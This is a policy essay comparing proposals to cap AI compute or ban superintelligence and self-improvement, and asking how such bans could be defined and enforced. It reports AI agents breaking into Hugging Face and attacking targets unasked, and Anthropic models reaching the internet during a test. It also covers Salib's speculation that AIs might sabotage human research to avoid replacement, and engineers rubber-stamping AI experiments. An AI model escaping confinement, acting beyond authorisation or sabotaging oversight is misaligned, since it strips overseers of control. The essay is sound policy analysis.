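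The training threshold matches the EU's, but ControlAI would make developers wait for permission.

By Aguirre's rough conversion, 10^17 FLOP/s is about 100 H100s. A data centre of that size, running without a break, would need

10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^17 FLOP/s = 10^8 seconds,

or a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. Regulators would therefore know about a cluster well before its owner could use it for a large training run. They would also have to license many modest research clusters that will never train anything close to the frontier.

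*A Narrow Path* also includes the outright limits shown in the comparison of plans above, 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for running speed. The later proposal has only the licence thresholds. It also mentions general intelligence benchmarks, and would have an AI Safety Board, advised by a group of scientists, set the thresholds and decide which capabilities require a licence.

In practice, the limit on general intelligence would work much like a compute threshold. Suppose a company found a way to train a superhuman system with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. ControlAI says its bans apply to models below the thresholds, so the system would be illegal. But the company wouldn't have needed a training licence, and the regulator might not know the system existed. The compute licence would help only if the data centre noticed what its customer was doing.

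The plan would give national regulators harsh powers and enough independence to use them against politicians' wishes. They could stop a training run or a whole project, permanently revoke a licence, have a team dismissed and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. In an emergency, the plan would have cloud providers or developers shut a model down. The later proposal mentions taking away licences, deleting AI systems and criminal prosecution, and it would let the AI Safety Board order a model or application shut down.

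These penalties would work best against large companies, because a company with billions of dollars in data centres has a great deal to lose without its licence. A small group below the thresholds would not have a licence, so revoking one is no threat to it. Deleting a system works only if the regulator can find every copy, and someone who had stolen or downloaded the parameters could keep running them.

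### From a plan to a bill

ControlAI has since focused on getting legislatures to act. Under its Direct Institutional Plan, supporters design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then try to persuade everyone involved in the democratic process, including lawmakers, officials and journalists. Countries would pass the rules at home first, then build enough pressure for a treaty.

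The policies in that plan differ a little from the four conditions. ControlAI asks governments to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit dangerous capabilities such as automated AI research and hacking, require companies to demonstrate safety before they run a system, and license advanced AI development. Because the first ban covers only deliberate development, a company that produced a superintelligence by accident wouldn't have broken it, though it would probably have broken other rules. The plan also names hacking, which the four conditions don't, and hacking is easier to test for than general intelligence.

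The campaign has had some success in Britain. ControlAI says that more than 20 parliamentarians supported it within three months, over a third of those it had briefed, and its *Campaign Statement* puts the total at more than 100. These numbers are weak evidence of support for a ban, because they count supporters of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which could mean much less. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back the bill, which is better evidence. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the debate by thanking ControlAI for its support.

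ControlAI wrote the British bill with the help of Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, as it explains in *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* prohibits developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom. The ban on operation is important because a company could otherwise build a system abroad and run it in Britain. The bill would also have the country take the first steps towards negotiating an international agreement.

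Alex Sobel, the MP who introduced it, gave his reasons in an article for PoliticsHome. He thinks that no one will be able to control a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods, and that it will resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. He therefore regards it as a threat to everyone, including the country that built it, rather than as a weapon that a country could own.

Sobel has also argued for an amendment that would give Britain an AI "kill switch". As quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI's other definitions compare AI with people. Miotti's, for instance, is AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks. The amendment instead describes what the system could do to a country,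 which a court might find easier to judge. But a system would have to be capable of all three things, so one that could wipe out a bank's records and evade its operators, but not upset relations between states, would seem to fall outside the definition.

### Superintelligence and its precursors

In 2026 ControlAI rejected another way of limiting compute, a proposed moratorium on building new data centres in the United States. Leahy and Alfour gave the group's position in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, where they also rejected the opposite policy of deregulating AI companies.

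Leahy and Alfour object first that a moratorium on new data centres in the United States doesn't address superintelligence. AI companies want data centres to build more powerful systems, and if they couldn't build new ones they would spend the money on other ways of doing so, such as improving their algorithms. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000. Training an equivalent model now costs about $73, nearly 600 times less. With better algorithms, existing data centres could run much more powerful models. Companies could also build new data centres in other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates. A US moratorium wouldn't bind Chinese companies either, and some of them, including Alibaba, openly say they are trying to build superintelligence.

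The GPT-2 comparison probably overstates what better algorithms can do. It measures cost in dollars, so cheaper and faster chips account for part of the saving. It also measures the cost of matching an old model, which is easier than building a more capable one.

These objections are strong against a halt to construction but weaker against the caps in the previous section. Aguirre's limit would cover training runs in existing data centres. In his example of how it might begin, the United States would also apply it to any company using American-made chips, so a company couldn't escape it by moving to the Emirates. The objection about algorithms does apply to his cap, and also to ControlAI's own licence threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would catch fewer dangerous models as methods improved unless the Safety Board kept lowering it.

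Leahy and Alfour also object that the moratorium would be unilateral disarmament. To explain this, they distinguish superintelligence, meaning systems powerful enough to outsmart, outdo and outcompete humanity, from its precursors. Precursors are all the tools, techniques, equipment and resources critical to developing superintelligence, including compute and the AI systems people use today.

Precursors are valuable in themselves. Armies use them, and Leahy and Alfour point to the war between Russia and Ukraine and the recent conflict between the United States and Iran. They describe Anthropic's model Claude Mythos as already superhuman at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has led to breakthroughs in biology, and programmers use AI for most software development tasks. If the United States alone stopped building data centres, it would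 lose some of these advantages and could only hope that China did the same. Leahy and Alfour therefore want to limit precursors through agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined.

Some advocates of a ban think a country should ban superintelligence without waiting for others to do the same. They argue that no one could control it, so it could stage a coup against the government that allowed it. In their view, a country that gives it up loses nothing of value, even if its rivals keep developing it.

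This is a serious argument for banning a capability before capping compute, since it counters the objection that a country acting alone would only hurt itself. It depends on the claim that superintelligence can't be controlled. A politician who thinks American engineers could control it will see a ban as disarmament too, and perhaps the most reckless kind. Even on Leahy and Alfour's assumptions, a ban would prevent some useful systems that it doesn't prohibit, because companies don't know how close a new model is to the banned capability and cautious ones would stop early.

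The distinction also fits awkwardly with ControlAI's other proposals. The Direct Institutional Plan calls on individual countries to immediately prohibit precursors, including automated AI research and hacking. Leahy and Alfour write that a unilateral ban on any precursor would be a blow to the United States. Automated AI research certainly seems to be a technique critical to developing superintelligence. If it counts as a precursor in Leahy and Alfour's sense, the ban on AIs improving AIs would have to wait for an international agreement, whereas *A Narrow Path* proposes that countries adopt it at once.

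The British bill would restrict precursors at home, and ControlAI's draft allows prohibiting some of what it restricts. Licensing a data centre is much milder than forbidding it, so the group could consistently support licences in one country and oppose a moratorium in another. Britain also has much less compute than the United States and would give up less by acting first. But neither point shows how the United States could ban automated AI research on its own without the drawbacks that Leahy and Alfour describe.

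### Other lists of red lines

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West also agreed on five red lines for AI at a meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They said AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance, take actions that unduly increase their own power, or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. AI systems should not be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead their designers or regulators about how close they are to crossing one of the other lines.

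The Global Call for AI Red Lines, of September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It left the choice of lines to them. The organisers' examples include uses of AI as well as capabilities.

In a statement published in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition only on the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The institute says the statement's signatories aren't asking for slower AI development and want controllable tools for particular problems in fields such as health, energy and education.

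| Property or use | ControlAI | Beijing red lines | Global Call (examples) | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI improving itself or other AIs | Banned | Banned without human approval and assistance | Banned without human authorisation | Not named |
| Copying itself | Banned if unauthorised | Banned without human approval and assistance | Banned without human authorisation | Not named |
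| Breaking out of its environment | Banned | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Having no safety case | Banned | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Surpassing humans in general | Banned | Not named | Not named | Banned |
| Cyberattacks | Hacking named as a precursor to prohibit | Banned if autonomous and seriously harmful | Uncontrolled release of dangerous hacking agents banned | Not named |
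| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Not named | Banned | Banned | Not named |
| Seeking power | Not named | Banned | Not named | Not named |
| Deceiving designers or regulators | Not named | Banned | Not named | Not named |
| Resisting shutdown | Shutdown procedures needed for a licence | Not named | Banned | Not named |
| Mass surveillance, or control of nuclear weapons | Not named | Not named | Banned | Not named |

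Three of the four forbid self-improvement, but they treat human approval differently. Under the Beijing red lines, a company could have an AI system design its successor as long as people approved the work and took part in it. ControlAI's ban has no such exception, and its rule on breakout can forbid access even when the operator has authorised it. The Beijing version would be much easier for AI companies to accept, because their engineers already supervise the AI systems that help with research. But it would do less to slow an intelligence explosion if the engineers came to approve whatever the system suggested.

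The lists also mix different kinds of rules. Self-copying is a capability of an AI system, power-seeking is a behavior, and mass surveillance is a use people make of the system. A fairly weak model may be good enough for surveillance, and no limit on training compute would prevent that, so anyone who wants to stop it needs a rule about use even if governments adopt a cap.

Signatories of the superintelligence statement want the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and there is strong public support. *A Narrow Path* proposes that governments aim for a 20-year ban and spend the time on the science that such a consensus would require. Miotti chose 20 years mostly because of how long governments take to act. But he agreed when the podcast's host said that people shouldn't develop superintelligence until they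 understand such systems and can make them act as intended, and that 20 years gives them a figure to unite around.

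## The case against relying on either rule

Many people who take the dangers of advanced AI seriously want neither a compute cap nor a capability ban. Some would slow AI development without stopping it, and others would regulate AI companies. Some critics doubt that compute predicts danger, or that an AI able to improve itself would choose to.

### Slowing down without stopping

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The programmer Simon Willison put the number of signatories at 1,324. According to Fortune (2026), they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

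According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI research if necessary and thought that no company or country could do this alone. They did not ask for a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both slowed down.

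*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors and, since about the summer, had been advancing drastically faster. The second was that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, attacking targets that no one had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

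He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners were already calling for one, because researchers couldn't have used the time well. Studying the dangers of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study them to learn how AI goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

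On 30 November, Amodei made his plan more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed that the law require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests, and give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. He also called for safety standards that become stricter as a model's capabilities increase. Under his plan, regulators could stop the training or release of a model that didn't meet those standards, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

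Amodei's most novel proposal would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve later models. This would slow the activity that ControlAI wants to ban. Anthropic will start with a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It has also postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January.

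Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h and revised that to 85 after reading the second, but he wants the driver to stop. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add 84 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would add roughly a year to a year and a half. The real delay would probably be shorter, since engineers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

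Others doubt that governments could enforce the plan. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi expects that a company acting in bad faith could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law but revealed little. He also says companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

In August the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the letter's reasoning. It found good evidence that companies are moving towards fully automated AI research, but was less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It also found "pacing" vague and proposed a narrower meaning, in which officials would work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff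 to safety research, to strengthening society's defences, or to helping people use existing AI.

For example, suppose a company's AI agents began to produce an advance as large as Claude Mythos every week. The company might then have to shift some of its chips from running the agents' experiments to serving customers. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. IFP does not think that current automation justifies such a requirement, but it wants a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to write guidelines before anyone needs them.

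In the meantime, IFP would judge policies by five criteria. They should

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks turn out to be unlikely;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

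IFP rejects broad bans, such as the proposed ban on data centres, because they would slow AI research and deprive people of computing power for solving other problems. It fears that politicians will rush to adopt such bans if a crisis comes and no one has prepared anything better.

MIRI's draft agreement would do badly on some of these criteria because it would cost a great deal if the danger turned out to be small and would give officials powers they could misuse. But Scher and colleagues want to act early because officials who waited for a threshold might set it too high and discover their mistake too late. IFP itself asks how much time policymakers would have to decide if capabilities kept growing exponentially.

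Measuring how fast AI is progressing could settle part of this dispute. In August, according to IFP, tests by the research institute Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration, although Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had begun a steeper trend. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Governments might still have time to notice a problem and respond at twice the speed, but at ten times the speed a company would make a year's progress in about five weeks, and the case for stopping beforehand would be much stronger.

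### What a halt would cost

Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If so, a 20-year ban would do terrible harm by delaying those cures.

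To see what the disagreement turns on, suppose that advanced AI would prevent six million deaths a year, and that a ban delayed it by ten years. The delay would cost 60 million lives. About eight billion people are alive today, and

60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075,

so the ban would still save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 of a percentage point. The figures are invented, and they leave out future generations, but even a very costly delay can be worth it if the ban removes a modest amount of risk. MIRI's researchers expect a ban to remove far more than that. Amodei thinks that careful companies can make the risk very small anyway, and that if democracies stopped, an authoritarian state might build the same technology. A ban that merely changed who built it first might not reduce the risk at all.

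Advocates of caps and bans also say these rules would sacrifice fewer benefits than this objection implies. MIRI's agreement would leave existing models in use, and neither MIRI nor the Future of Life Institute wants to stop specialised medical AI. If researchers can find most cures with specialised systems like AlphaFold, society would lose relatively little by banning general ones. Amodei's hopes for medicine probably depend on much more general AI, so results from specialised systems over the next few years would be useful evidence for both sides.

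Whether a halt is feasible depends partly on what each side would want if it trusted the other. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, suggests that the race to build AI may be closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either will go after a hare if he expects the other to leave. Each prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. The race would be a stag hunt if no one could control superintelligence, because the winner would lose too. If the winner could control it, each country would be tempted to cheat.

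According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would pursue agreements with China without relying on trust, while restricting its access to advanced chips. He also doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies.

The blogger thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, his main objection is practical, and a reliable way to verify such a pause might change his mind. If he wouldn't, the disagreement is about the benefits and about whether companies can build AI safely. Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't, but thezvi sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find that out in time.

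### Does more compute mean more danger?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. She also argued that regulators who rely on compute overestimate how well anyone can predict a model's abilities at a given scale. She was criticizing the thresholds in President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act, not compute caps.

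A few months later, OpenAI released a model that seemed to support her. Many people had expected its next leading model to take far more compute to train than GPT-4. Instead, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the new model, o1, reason before it answered, and o1 did better the longer it computed. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's vetoed bill.

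Heim and Koessler can reply to Hooker's objection by saying that a threshold is only a filter, but advocates of caps can't. Aguirre's speed limit partly meets the objection, because it would restrict a model that reasons for a long time at great speed. Hooker and MIRI agree that no one knows how much compute is dangerous, but MIRI takes this as a reason to set a very low cap.

A compute cap would become hard to defend if developers with little compute regularly built models as dangerous as the largest ones. So far the best-known escapes have involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have enormous amounts of compute. This only weakly supports caps, because a small laboratory might not notice or disclose a similar escape.

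### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, think lawmakers should regulate the companies that build the most advanced models instead of looking for the right property of a model to base rules on. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is about which developers should have legal duties, but many of its arguments also apply to caps and bans.

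One problem with a compute cap is that compute is hard to count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include failed training runs and the compute a model uses if it keeps learning after release. A large model might also discover a more efficient architecture, which the company then uses to train a small model. Under Aguirre's rule, the large model's training would seem to count towards the small one's total, unless a person had significantly changed the design. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that such questions each have several plausible answers, and companies would look for whichever kept them under the limit.

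A rule that names dangerous properties is weak in a different way, because researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. If discovering a dangerous ability brought a developer under the law, developers would also have a reason not to look for one. ControlAI's demand for a safety case mostly removes that incentive, because a developer that hadn't looked would have no evidence to show the regulator. The problem is worse under a ban that requires the government to prove that a model has the forbidden ability.

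As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or who plans to in the current year. They compare AI companies with banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does after shipping it, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. American regulators therefore approve drugs one at a time but regulate many banks as companies.

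A law like this could also cover dangers that don't come from any single model. A spy might steal an algorithm from a company with poor security, or a company might run hundreds of small models together, each trained with too little compute to reach a cap. A company could try to escape the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law can already treat related firms as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think evasion would be obvious, because only five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

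Small developers are the main gap. Suppose a laboratory that spends $30 million a year fine-tunes a free model, and the result can guide an amateur through making a deadly virus. The law wouldn't apply because the laboratory spends far less than $1 billion. Compute limits might not help either. Under MIRI's agreement, the laboratory would break the rule on existing models only if it used more than 10^23 FLOP. ControlAI would require a safety case, but the regulator might not know the laboratory existed.

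Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. If such models became common, governments might consider strict rules on who could possess and use them, but these rules would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. They are more confident that governments should spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure. In a note, they also allow for a law covering any developer whose model clearly has certain highly dangerous abilities. This law would cover small laboratories, but only after someone had found out what their models could do.

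A company-based rule is also incomplete for anyone who wants to stop superintelligence, because it specifies who must obey the law but not what the law forbids. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave that open, mentioning possibilities from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. A government could therefore apply Aguirre's cap or ControlAI's bans to large developers only. This would spare universities and small firms a lot of paperwork, but the law would not cover a small group that found a cheap way to build superintelligence.

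### Would an AI improve itself?

Many bans on self-improvement rest partly on the premise that an AI that could improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, questions this premise. He argues that a more capable successor would threaten the original AI in the same way that it would threaten people. He says the AI would "fear" its successor, using the word as a metaphor for how a system that pursues goals would behave.

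The danger comes from the way AI systems learn goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce, and it learned to value the keys themselves. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless.

An AI that trained a successor with the same rewards could run into the same problem. Salib imagines an AI that came to value bending metal after its makers rewarded it for producing paper clips. It trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, but the successor finds that casting the clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips but takes metal that the first AI would have bent, so the first AI would have done better not to build it.

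Whether an AI would act on this depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and making a successor share its goals. Salib thinks they will probably come in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can understand the danger, a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and no one has worked out how to give a powerful AI the right goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off when AI is about as capable as people, if AIs can influence it. People would then have time to work out how to give AI the right goals first. If that turned out to be easier than improving AI, that would be good news too, because people can already improve AI and so should be able to solve the easier problem.

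Competition might still push AIs to improve themselves, but Salib thinks they could coordinate better than people do, for example by showing one another their code. They might also sabotage human research to keep anyone from building their replacements, which would do little to reassure people who worry about losing control of AI.

Salib acknowledges a large gap in his argument as a case against bans: it excludes systems that people use as tools to improve AI, and he calls building them "a serious danger". AI companies now use their models in roughly this way, with people directing the work. ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs would cover this whether or not a model had goals of its own. Salib doesn't oppose regulation, but he would direct more of it at cyberattacks, deception and biological weapons.

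Salib's prediction has not had a fair test yet, because people still direct most AI research. The METR finding suggests that AI is speeding up progress rather than holding it back. There is also some evidence against his assumption that an AI's goals will usually refer to itself. Amodei describes the agents in the Hugging Face attack as sacrificing themselves for the group's success, and agents like that might not mind being replaced by a successor. Better evidence would come from models that could build a stronger successor and were free to refuse. If they regularly refused or sabotaged the work, Salib's argument would look much stronger, though a company could respond by training its models to cooperate.

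## Can the forbidden thing be defined?

A ban on AIs improving AIs needs a definition that an inspector could apply inside a company and a judge could apply afterwards. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who try to violate or get around their bill's prohibitions, and American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to understand what is forbidden.

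### AIs improving AIs

ControlAI's rule forbids an AI from playing a major part in research that improves AI, but lets it correct typos or write a trivial function. Soon after *A Narrow Path* came out, a critic argued that this boundary would be either too strict for companies ever to accept or too loose to achieve much.

A programmer at an AI company who needs a function that tries out different training settings may ask an AI assistant for a first version and then edit it, as many programmers now do. The help looks minor because the programmer could have written the function alone, but it may turn an afternoon's work into ten minutes. If such help counts as trivial, a thousand instances of it are also legal, and together they could greatly speed up the company's research. If it counts as major, almost every AI developer is breaking the law. The critic also expected companies to strongly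 oppose this condition, because it obstructs the research they exist to do.

ControlAI replied that limiting the rule to "found systems", those a computer arrives at by optimisation, made the policy significantly less burdensome. The critic asked whether the definition would still cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, and it would, because their parameters all come from optimisation.

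The definition is fairly clear, and a court could apply it by asking how the developer obtained the parameters. But it determines only which machines the rule covers, and the critic's complaint was about how much those machines may do. It also creates some odd exemptions. A hand-written program that tests a thousand training settings overnight is not a found system, though it may improve a model more than a chatbot that tidies up code. A program written by a chatbot is neither hand-written nor found directly by an optimiser, so a company might have a chatbot write an ordinary program that redesigns models, then argue that the program is exempt.

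In Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, a participant in a June 2025 hackathon also began by correcting vague definitions in the plan, then argued that its policies on capabilities were technically unsound.

### Four places to draw the line

By 2026, AI companies were publishing figures on how much of their work AI does. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled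 researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities.

Whether any of this is illegal depends on where the law draws the line.

**AI writes training code.** Anthropic would almost certainly breach a ban defined this way. The 80% figure covers all its merged code, including code for products, but some of the AI-written code very likely trains models. OpenAI would be in breach too, along with nearly every developer whose programmers use an assistant. A legislature could instead limit the share of training code that AI writes, but lines of code are a poor measure of who did the thinking. One engineer might invent a training method, describe it in a paragraph and have Claude write 2,000 lines to carry it out, while another might ask Claude for an idea and type the ten lines herself.

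**AI chooses the experiments.** IFP divides AI research into software engineering, including writing the code for experiments, and research taste, meaning deciding which experiments are worth trying. The evidence on taste is less clear, but in one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses over five to seven days. They achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time achieved 23%. If "leading" research includes choosing experiments, Anthropic would probably be in breach for about a quarter of its work. OpenAI could answer that people choose what its intern works on. But a task that takes several days involves many smaller choices, such as which setting to test next. Hand-written search programs have made such choices for years, and the law would have to say which ones count.

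**AI runs the whole cycle.** The AI would propose an idea, write the code, run the experiment, interpret the result and train the next model, with no person involved. No company appears to have done this. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Some parts of the cycle are further along. According to Anthropic, success on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun a published paper's analysis and get the same results, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. A ban defined this way would be the easiest of the four for a court to apply and the closest to what people mean by recursive self-improvement. But it would take effect very late,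 and a company could stay legal by leaving one step to a person.

**AI speeds up progress by more than a set factor.** METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which would breach a limit of 1.5 but probably not a limit of 2. This rule targets what governments fear most directly, but it is also the hardest to measure. Someone has to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI, and separate AI's effect from other causes of faster progress, such as doubling its stock of chips. IFP points out that full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their current rate if something else, such as a shortage of data, held them back. A laboratory with no human researchers could then stay within the limit.

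Spending is easier to audit. Willison described a chart, apparently from OpenAI, in which AI spending per researcher rose from about 150 in early July 2026 to roughly 600 by late August. He guessed that the jump came when employees got access to the model that became Astra. An auditor could check such a figure against the company's accounts, but it would not show whether the money was spent on designing a better model or on summarising meetings.

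| What the law forbids | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writing training code | In breach | In breach | Nearly all in breach |
| AI choosing experiments | Probably in breach | Arguable | Little public evidence |
| AI running the whole cycle | Not in breach | Not in breach | None apparent |
| AI speeding up progress past a set factor | In breach at 1.5, probably not at 2 | No comparable figure | No comparable figures |

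A ban on AI writing training code would outlaw the way the industry normally works, and a ban on automating the whole cycle might come too late to help. The rule about experiments looks like the most practical of the four, since it restricts a decision that companies could still hand back to people. How well it worked would depend on what counted as a person's decision.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, suggested a rule that doesn't require measuring AI's role. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. Howard himself doesn't want to slow self-improvement. He was criticising Anthropic, which he said had done the opposite of what his rule requires by using its top model for its own research while threatening to sabotage others who tried to do the same.

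He thinks that, by definition, the frontier could not advance under this rule. That seems wrong, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one. This would advance the frontier, and the restriction would pass to the rival. Someone would also have to rank the models, including unreleased ones.

### The person who approves everything

The Beijing red line forbids AI to improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Suppose an AI system proposes 200 experiments a day and an engineer has to approve each one. At two minutes each, that takes six hours and forty minutes. The engineer will probably start to skim, and after a month in which nearly all the proposals were good, she may approve them in a batch, giving explicit approval to every experiment without judging any of them.

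According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), it remains unclear what makes human approval meaningful. The paper came out of a two-day workshop where 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government discussed the red line and generally agreed on two thresholds and four policy recommendations.

Courts can sometimes recognise empty approval after the fact. In 2010, lawyers in American foreclosure cases showed that bank employees had signed thousands of sworn statements without checking them, and the banks later paid billions of dollars to settle. An inspector at an AI company could look at similar evidence, such as how long the engineer spent on each proposal, how many she rejected, and whether she could explain what the last ten were for. The law could also require her to write down her reasons before an experiment starts. None of this would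 help much if the system understood the research better than she did, because she might read every proposal carefully and still have no good grounds for refusing.

Some researchers want this kind of collaboration. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) think AI developers should aim for "co-improvement", in which people and AI systems do AI research together from the first idea to the experiment, rather than AI that improves itself. They expect this to speed up research and to be safer. It would satisfy the Beijing red line but break ControlAI's rule, so two rules that both forbid AI to improve AI differ on whether to allow one of the main ways researchers hope to make AI safe.

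Another loophole concerns what counts as improving. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an essay that calls for a moratorium on AIs that improve themselves or train others, distinguishes closed-loop systems, which adjust to the results of their own actions, from open-loop systems, which don't. A system can look open at one level and be closed at another. For example, a chatbot whose parameters never change may still get better at its job by keeping notes on what worked and reading them before each new task. A ban that mentioned only training would miss this, while a ban on any improvement would cover even an assistant that remembers how its user likes letters laid out.

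### Copying, escaping and surpassing

Autonomous replication is harder to define than it seems. A copy either exists or doesn't, but cloud services routinely start extra copies of a model when demand rises, without asking anyone. ControlAI and the Beijing scientists therefore forbid copying only when no one has authorised it, although a company could get around this by authorising all copying in advance. A rule against putting a copy on someone's computer without the owner's consent would resemble existing laws on hacking, but it wouldn't cover an AI that copied itself to a server it had rented. It would also be unclear whether a smaller model that the AI had trained on its own outputs counted as a copy. Inspectors might do better with a rule that the operator must be able to list every copy and shut each one down. They could check this by picking a copy and asking the operator to stop it.

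A ban on breakout has to define the boundary that a system must not cross. When Anthropic's models reached the internet during a test, the company blamed a misunderstanding about the set-up. The models broke out if the boundary is what the operator intended, but perhaps not if it is the actual technical barrier, which may not have blocked them. The first definition would punish a developer for a harmless accident, while the second would reward careless developers, since a system that no one has confined can't break out. ControlAI's proposed power to forbid access that is "unsafe by design" would address some of this.

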